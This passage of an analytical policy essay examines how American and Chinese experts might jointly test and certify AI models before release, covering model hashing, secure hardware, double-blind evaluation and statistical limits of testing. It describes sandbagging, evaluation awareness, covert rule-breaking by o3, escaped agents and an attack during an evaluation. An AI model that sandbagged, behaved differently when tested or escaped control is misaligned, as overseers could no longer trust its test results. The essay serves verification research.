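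Using both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" does no harm while the governments are only talking. The choice of term would matter in an agreement on testing, which would have to define the models it covered. "Super intelligence" could mean only a few of the most powerful systems, or none that exist yet, while "artificial intelligence" includes software that sorts photographs.

The incident channel also lacked most details. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out in September that the White House had given no starting date and had not explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

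American specialists have suggested some answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

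The channel's hardest task would be to show that an incident was accidental. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that AI agents entering its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A denial would not help much, because a government that had ordered an attack would also deny it.

An early warning would be more convincing. Suppose the probability that a government warns the other side before that side notices anything is 0.6 if its agents escaped by accident and 0.05 if it planned an attack. The likelihood ratio in favour of an accident is then 12, the same as for the sceptical expert who approved the invented dam. But the government has to know about the accident in time. In July OpenAI identified its agents four days after the victim had gone public, and a government that relied on the company for information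 could not have warned anyone sooner. The domestic reporting that Triolo discusses therefore has to come before any agreement between the two governments, and companies need to detect an escape before they can report it.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was friendly but that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The next day Trump said that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), he did not explain what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

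Bessent was more specific about military AI, saying that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Testing a model would not show whether armed forces were keeping this promise, because it concerns how they use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

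The presidents' meeting was separate from the dialogue between officials. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in late November that the two sides had confirmed the next round of that dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the round took place, and neither government is known to have published an account of it. Even in a successful round, officials would only have discussed AI systems, without inspecting any.

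### What each side wants from testing

Bessent made the clearest American statement about testing in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, where he said that he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) has the fuller text, in which he also spoke of preventing misunderstandings. He has named agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible subjects for the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

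These subjects suit cooperation between rivals, because neither government gains if a terrorist group learns to make a biological weapon. But the two sides can exchange best practices without showing each other their models. An American laboratory could explain how it tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a Chinese one could adopt the method, but each country would still have to trust the other's reported results. The exchange would most resemble the step in joint fact-finding where the parties agree on methods, which is useful in itself and much easier than giving each other access to models.

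Chinese officials have talked more about who should govern AI than about what a test should measure. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States, but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). He spoke of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". On reciprocal terms, American experts could examine a Chinese model only if Chinese experts could examine an American one, much as Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants. The American government would find that difficult, since Bessent has said that American companies must keep their technological lead.

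The United Nations has an independent scientific panel on AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the separate *International AI Safety Report*. Both draw on experts from many countries. They review published research and summarise what scientists agree on, which can give governments a shared vocabulary and a list of dangers to test for. They do not inspect particular systems, so a member can help write that some models assist with hacking without seeing the test records of a company's unreleased model. Rivals find it easier to sit together on these panels because nobody has to disclose anything.

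Several American analysts doubt that the two governments will go much further soon. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that relations would allow. He argued that China was near enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which complicates cooperation. Chan told The Straits Times that a treaty like those on arms control was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, though he thought Trump was freer to allow talks because he was confident in the American lead.

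Events since the Shenzhen meeting support their caution. On 4 December Guo accused the United States of building a "technological iron curtain" through its export controls. Washington had recently stopped Chinese companies from remotely renting advanced AI chips in other countries, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Beijing has proposed its own controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can hack. A joint test of hacking ability would have to use such a tool, so without an exemption the Chinese rule could keep foreign experts away from the models that most need testing.

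## What a joint panel could certify about an AI model before release

An AI model, unlike a dam, can be copied, retrained or reconfigured within hours, so a panel of American and Chinese experts would have to establish which model it was testing before it could say anything about safety. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give three requirements for a trustworthy test: the testers must have the right model, each side must be able to keep its secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. They considered the first two problems nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though perhaps not on existing chips, and expected the third to need lengthy scientific work.

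### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

Developers often modify a model after outside testers have seen it and before customers do. Customers can't tell, because they see only the model's name. That name covers the weights, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), any tools and filters, and the computers that run them.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) checked whether a model name leads to one fixed combination of these parts. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 responses. Each response carried a code that OpenAI had introduced to identify the set-up behind it. A version of GPT-4o dated May 2024 returned the fewest different codes, 37, while GPT-4.1 returned 223. The weights may not have changed, since the code also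 depends on servers and software, and OpenAI has not published exactly what it covers. But an auditor could not have used the name or the code to confirm that customers were getting the model she had tested.

The panel could identify the exact weights with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from them. The hash does not reveal the weights, so the panel can print it in the certificate. The panel can hash the system prompt, tools and filters in the same way.

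A dishonest developer could still publish the right hash and run a different model. The proposed safeguard is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only approved code and stops even the computer's owner from reading its contents. The chip uses its own secret key to sign hashes of what it has loaded, and outsiders compare these with the hashes in the certificate. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working deployment. Its software first checks that the chips are in their secure mode, then compares the weights and settings with fixed hashes, and loads the model only if they match.

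This protection depends on the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues doubt that current AI chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such protections, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's security technologies in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that commercial chip security still fell well short of what would stop a state with physical access, although the gap was narrowing.

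The largest developers have also not made the check available. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents using this secure hardware to run models for customers.

An audit trail can show that a released model came from the tested one through a limited number of recorded changes. This suits developers, who rarely release exactly what they tested. Each step is signed, so nobody can alter the record unnoticed. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype that produces signed training records, but so far only for models trained on tables and images, which are much simpler to build than large language models.

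A third approach is to monitor the data centre from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash everything entering and leaving the building. The inspector receives only the hashes. She later picks some at random, and the developer has to produce the original data and show, in a secure facility, that the declared model generated it. Random sampling works here as it would have for the plutonium containers. With 3,200 checks, she has a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer that misreports one record in a thousand (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰).

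Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The later step of rerunning the model and getting the same output is a separate problem, because large models do not always repeat a calculation exactly.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a reliable way to prove that a released model is the same one that was tested was one to four years away. Two years later the separate parts of such a proof work in demonstrations, but no developer is known to have given a rival government a complete one.

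### Hiding the weights from the tester and the questions from the developer

A developer that hands over its weights could lose a product that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Governments also want to keep weights from hostile states. If testers hand over their questions instead, the developer could train the model on them, and a pass would then mean very little.

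*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a double-blind test in which neither the developer nor the auditor sees the other's material. The developer loads the model into secure hardware, and the auditor loads the questions and the program that marks the answers. The hardware runs the test, signs the result and sends it to a public register.

Google DeepMind and outside evaluators put a version of this into practice in August 2026. The evaluators, AVERI, a research institute for AI testing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software, so it is not a neutral source. But the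 tests were an advance on its earlier trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that trial as small-scale, and it used only public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Google DeepMind (2026) explained that Google Cloud's secure computing service kept each side's material private. Google owned both the model and the cloud. An evaluator that trusts Google may accept this arrangement, but a Chinese laboratory would have the same worry as a warhead inspector who must use the host's measuring equipment.

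For rival countries, Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster of computers that both sides guard, though nobody has yet built one for this purpose. The inspecting country supplies the chips, installs them in an inner room and operates them, so it knows the test isn't rigged. The host country guards the outer room. It blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much data goes out, so it knows the model's weights stay inside.

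Releasing only a pass or a fail from the cluster, like the lights on an information barrier, would protect secrets but make for a poor test, because experts often learn most from reading a model's answers and trying something new. Scher and Thiergart add that good tests may require access to the model's inner workings, or permission to train it further. Baker and colleagues consider letting people test the model interactively inside the cluster, but warn that this makes secrets harder to protect.

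The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also agreed in March 2026 to research private testing methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement covers only research and does not provide for tests with China.

### What a rival gains from the test itself

A sealed test could still help a rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compare four kinds of joint work and find that rivals can share verification research and agreed safety procedures more easily than testing infrastructure or the tests themselves.

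Their main concern about testing is that it could reveal methods of elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A country that learned a better technique from a joint test could use it to improve its own models. A precise test of a dangerous ability would also give anyone who wanted that ability a score to aim for. Testers might abuse privileged access to the other side's systems, or have to discuss national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.

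Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid much of this by testing for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased answers. These tests would be good practice for a joint panel, but they would not cover the dangers that make one worth having.

Even a bare result reveals some information. If a panel found that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the rival country would learn that current methods can produce such a model. Results every few months would also show how fast the developer was improving. The rival may already know much of this from using the developer's released products, so a result reveals the most when the model is far ahead of anything on the market.

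The best available protection is to keep each side's elicitation methods sealed, release only the agreed finding, and test for a danger that neither government wants to spread. The United States shared safety technology on those terms in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and that the locks were simple enough to explain without exposing weapon secrets. But methods for testing AI are harder to separate from methods for improving it.

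### What a clean test can prove

Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed simple additions to finished models, such as better instructions or access to tools, and estimated in 2023 that most of them helped as much as training with more than five times the computing power. Evaluators with a month and a small budget are unlikely to find everything that millions of users will find later.

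Sandbagging, in which the developer or the model itself deliberately lowers the model's test scores, makes this worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which Jordan Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025, reports an experiment with five models. One team trained some of them to hide part of their ability, and a second team could not reliably identify which. A little further training restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. A panel should therefore insist on the right to train the model during the test. This would give it a better estimate of what the model can do, even if it could not prove that anyone had cheated. Scher and Thiergart warn that ruling out sandbagging may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

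Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens the evidence that tests provide about its behaviour. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from tests and from real use. In random pairs of one test and one real transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

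Awareness of being tested also appears to change models' behaviour. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

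Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, rare failures are hard to exclude. Suppose a panel runs a model 3,000 times and never sees a forbidden action. If the model fails independently with probability p on each run, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that the record allows at 95 per cent confidence, the panel sets this chance to 0.05:

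p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.1 per cent. At a million runs a day, the higher rate would mean about 1,000 failures a day.

| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate at 95 per cent confidence | Failures a day at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Up to 1 |

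The table applies only if the test runs are independent and resemble real use. Thirty questions, each worded in a hundred slightly different ways, are not 3,000 independent runs. If the model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 runs provide evidence, and the limit rises from 1,000 failures a day to 10,000. The calculation also does not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds one request that works can send it repeatedly, however rare such requests are among ordinary users.

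More runs cannot make up for weak elicitation. Suppose the testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability one time in four, however many questions they ask. A dangerous model then passes at least a quarter of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of at most 4 (1 ÷ 0.25). If the panel had put the chance that the model is safe at 70 per cent, a pass would raise it to 90 per cent at most. A failed test is stronger evidence, because a model without the ability can seldom show it by accident. With present methods, a joint panel could be much more confident in calling a model dangerous than in calling it safe.

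### The missing standard

Japan's regulator could compare the Fukushima discharge with a ceiling of 0.05 millisieverts a year. AI has no equivalent limit that the United States and China both accept. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule about a measurable quantity, such as a test score or the computing power used in training, may not prevent harmful abilities. A model might score below the limit on a written biology test and still be a patient and effective tutor for someone planning an attack. They suggest cautious limits that the parties review regularly, with officials and affected groups involved as well as engineers.

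The two governments would also disagree about what counts as safety. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold socialist values, and no American agency would accept that as a safety test. A panel would have to leave such questions out and certify one narrow claim.

The most promising kind of claim compares people who have the model with people who do not. In an uplift study, researchers give two groups of volunteers a task and let only one group use the model. For a dangerous subject, the task is a harmless substitute that requires similar skills. The standard could be that the model raises the success rate by no more than 5 percentage points. This limit would be a political choice about acceptable risk, which the governments would have to make before the test.

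Such a study needs many people. Suppose each group has 200 volunteers and 20 per cent of both groups succeed. The standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 200) = 0.04

At 95 per cent confidence, the model could still have raised success by up to 6.6 points (1.645 × 4), so the study would not meet the 5-point standard even though the two groups did equally well. Meeting it would take about 350 people in each group. The panel would also have to defend the assumption that success at the substitute task predicts success at the real one, an assumption nobody can ethically check.

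### How quickly a finding lapses

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became noticeably more eager to agree with its users. Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied. This was an ordinary commercial update with no intent to deceive.

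An AI system can also change without new training. If a developer gives a chatbot access to laboratory software or deletes one line of its instructions, the system can do different things even though the weights and their hash stay the same. Even if the developer changes nothing, an old finding may become doubtful if a researcher elsewhere discovers a better elicitation technique.

A certificate for a model could therefore go out of date much faster than one for a reactor. If a developer changed the system every two weeks, and each change had a 5 per cent chance of taking it outside the standard, the chance that it still met the standard after six months, or 13 changes, would be 51 per cent (0.95¹³).

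The technical remedy is a check that runs whenever the system starts. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates one for AI agents. Before an agent runs, a monitor compares its model, its tools and a hash of its instructions with the approved versions, and blocks the agent if any of them differ. The simulation uses simple comparisons within a single program, so it does not test whether the check would still work if the operator were dishonest. The deployment described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* comes closer, because secure hardware attests to the hashes.

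Outsiders can also look for changes without the developer's help. They send a released model a fixed set of questions, record the pattern of its answers and repeat the test later. Ristea and Mavroudis expect this to eventually reveal many ordinary updates. The method would not catch a developer that recognised the questions and adjusted the new version to answer them as the old one had.

Every edit changes a model's hash, even a trivial one, so a rule that any change voids the certificate would be unworkable. The parties would need to agree in advance which changes require a new test, which require only a notice to the panel, and who decides doubtful cases.

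### An illustration: one danger and two states

The following design is an illustration that neither government has proposed. It covers only the danger that a model could help someone make biological weapons, where the two governments' interests overlap.

| Part | Illustrative rule | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Without its filters, the named model does not raise untrained people's success at agreed harmless tasks by more than 5 percentage points over web search | Uplift studies exist; the two states have agreed no limit |
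| Identity | The certificate prints hashes of the weights, instructions, tools and filters | Hashes exist; proof that customers receive the same system is a prototype |
| Members | Two from each state, from different institutions, and three outsiders whom those four choose | Exists in other fields |
| Test site | A cluster in a third country; the inspecting state runs the machines and the host state controls what leaves | Only proposed |
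| Secret tests | Each state submits sealed questions and elicitation methods | Prototype |
| Decision | Five votes of seven, with at least one from each state | Similar rules exist in other fields |
| Published text | The claim, hashes, number of tests, margin of error, named votes, dissents and anything the panel could not examine | Exists in other fields |
| Expiry | 90 days after signature | Only proposed for AI |
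| Triggers for a retest | Further training, new tools, a relevant change of instructions, a serious incident or a better elicitation technique | Automatic checks are prototypes; the rest is only proposed |

The claim concerns the model without its filters, so the claim would remain useful if somebody stole the weights. A thief could retrain the model, so the panel's testers would need permission to retrain it too. A very capable model might fail this test even if its filters blocked nearly every dangerous request. The panel could then examine the filtered product for a separate, weaker certificate, which would lapse if the weights were stolen.

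The panel would start with the sealed questions. If the model scored far below the level at which earlier studies had found real help, the panel could skip the trial with 700 volunteers, the slowest and most expensive step. The volunteers would work at the test site because the model's answers could not leave it.

The invented members from before each accept a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Under the voting rule, if all seven judge independently, the panel approves 96 per cent of safe models and 0.4 per cent of unsafe ones. If each government tells its two members how to vote, the panel approves 81 per cent of safe models and 2 per cent of unsafe ones. If a test misled every member, the panel would approve far more unsafe models than this.

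The host government would hold back wide release for at most 60 days while the panel worked. After that, the release could go ahead without a certificate, and the panel would publish that it had not finished. The other state would therefore have no veto, and the developer would still have a reason to cooperate early. Developers would probably still find 60 days long in a market where competitors release new models every few months.

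Baker and colleagues describe three sources of evidence that depend on people and could supplement hardware checks: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. An engineer who knew that her company had tested one model and released another could tell the panel through a protected channel. Such programmes need little new technology, but they work only if staff dare to speak, which would be hard for them in a country that punishes disclosure to foreigners.

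### Would it be worth having?

Supporters can point out that much of the design already exists in some form. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check one another's compliance in six largely independent ways, so no single chip or inspector would have to be perfect. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, and that tests could ease a race by reassuring each country that the other was not rushing ahead. Bucknall and colleagues say that joint work on verification helps both sides trust the tools they will later need. On this view, a narrow finding about one danger is useful even if every other question about the model stays open.

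One objection is that the tests would leak capabilities. Keeping the questions sealed and reporting minimal results reduces this risk, but nobody can guarantee that current hardware would keep out a hostile state. Governments that fear this could begin with models whose weights are already public. They would learn how to run a panel together, though not how to protect a secret model.

The danger of false assurance is harder to reduce. Scher and Thiergart themselves warn against relying on current tests to establish how a model will behave, partly because developers might corrupt them. A certificate about biological weapons would not cover hacking, yet a company could advertise its model as approved by Washington and Beijing. The panel can state the limits of its finding and give it an expiry date, but as on the Nile, it cannot stop a government or a company from citing the finding without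 those limits.

Others would object that testing a finished model comes too late. A panel that waits until just before release cannot prevent harm a model does during training or testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which is some evidence for this concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Someone who accepts their argument could see a release certificate as permission to continue building.

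Governments would still need testing if they limited AI development, because they would have to know which models had come close to the limit. Many of the tools used for joint testing, such as hashes, network monitors and jointly guarded computers, could also help enforce that limit. Negotiating a certificate would distract governments from setting limits if it took years and they treated the certificate as a substitute. A narrow joint test used to develop these tools would be much less of a distraction.

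Progress with cooperative partners suggests how long that development might take. OpenMined's software was used to test an obsolete model with public questions in 2024 and a commercial model with secret questions in 2026, and the companies and institutes involved wanted the tests to succeed. Two rival governments would have to repeat that work while each suspected the other of trying to steal its models.
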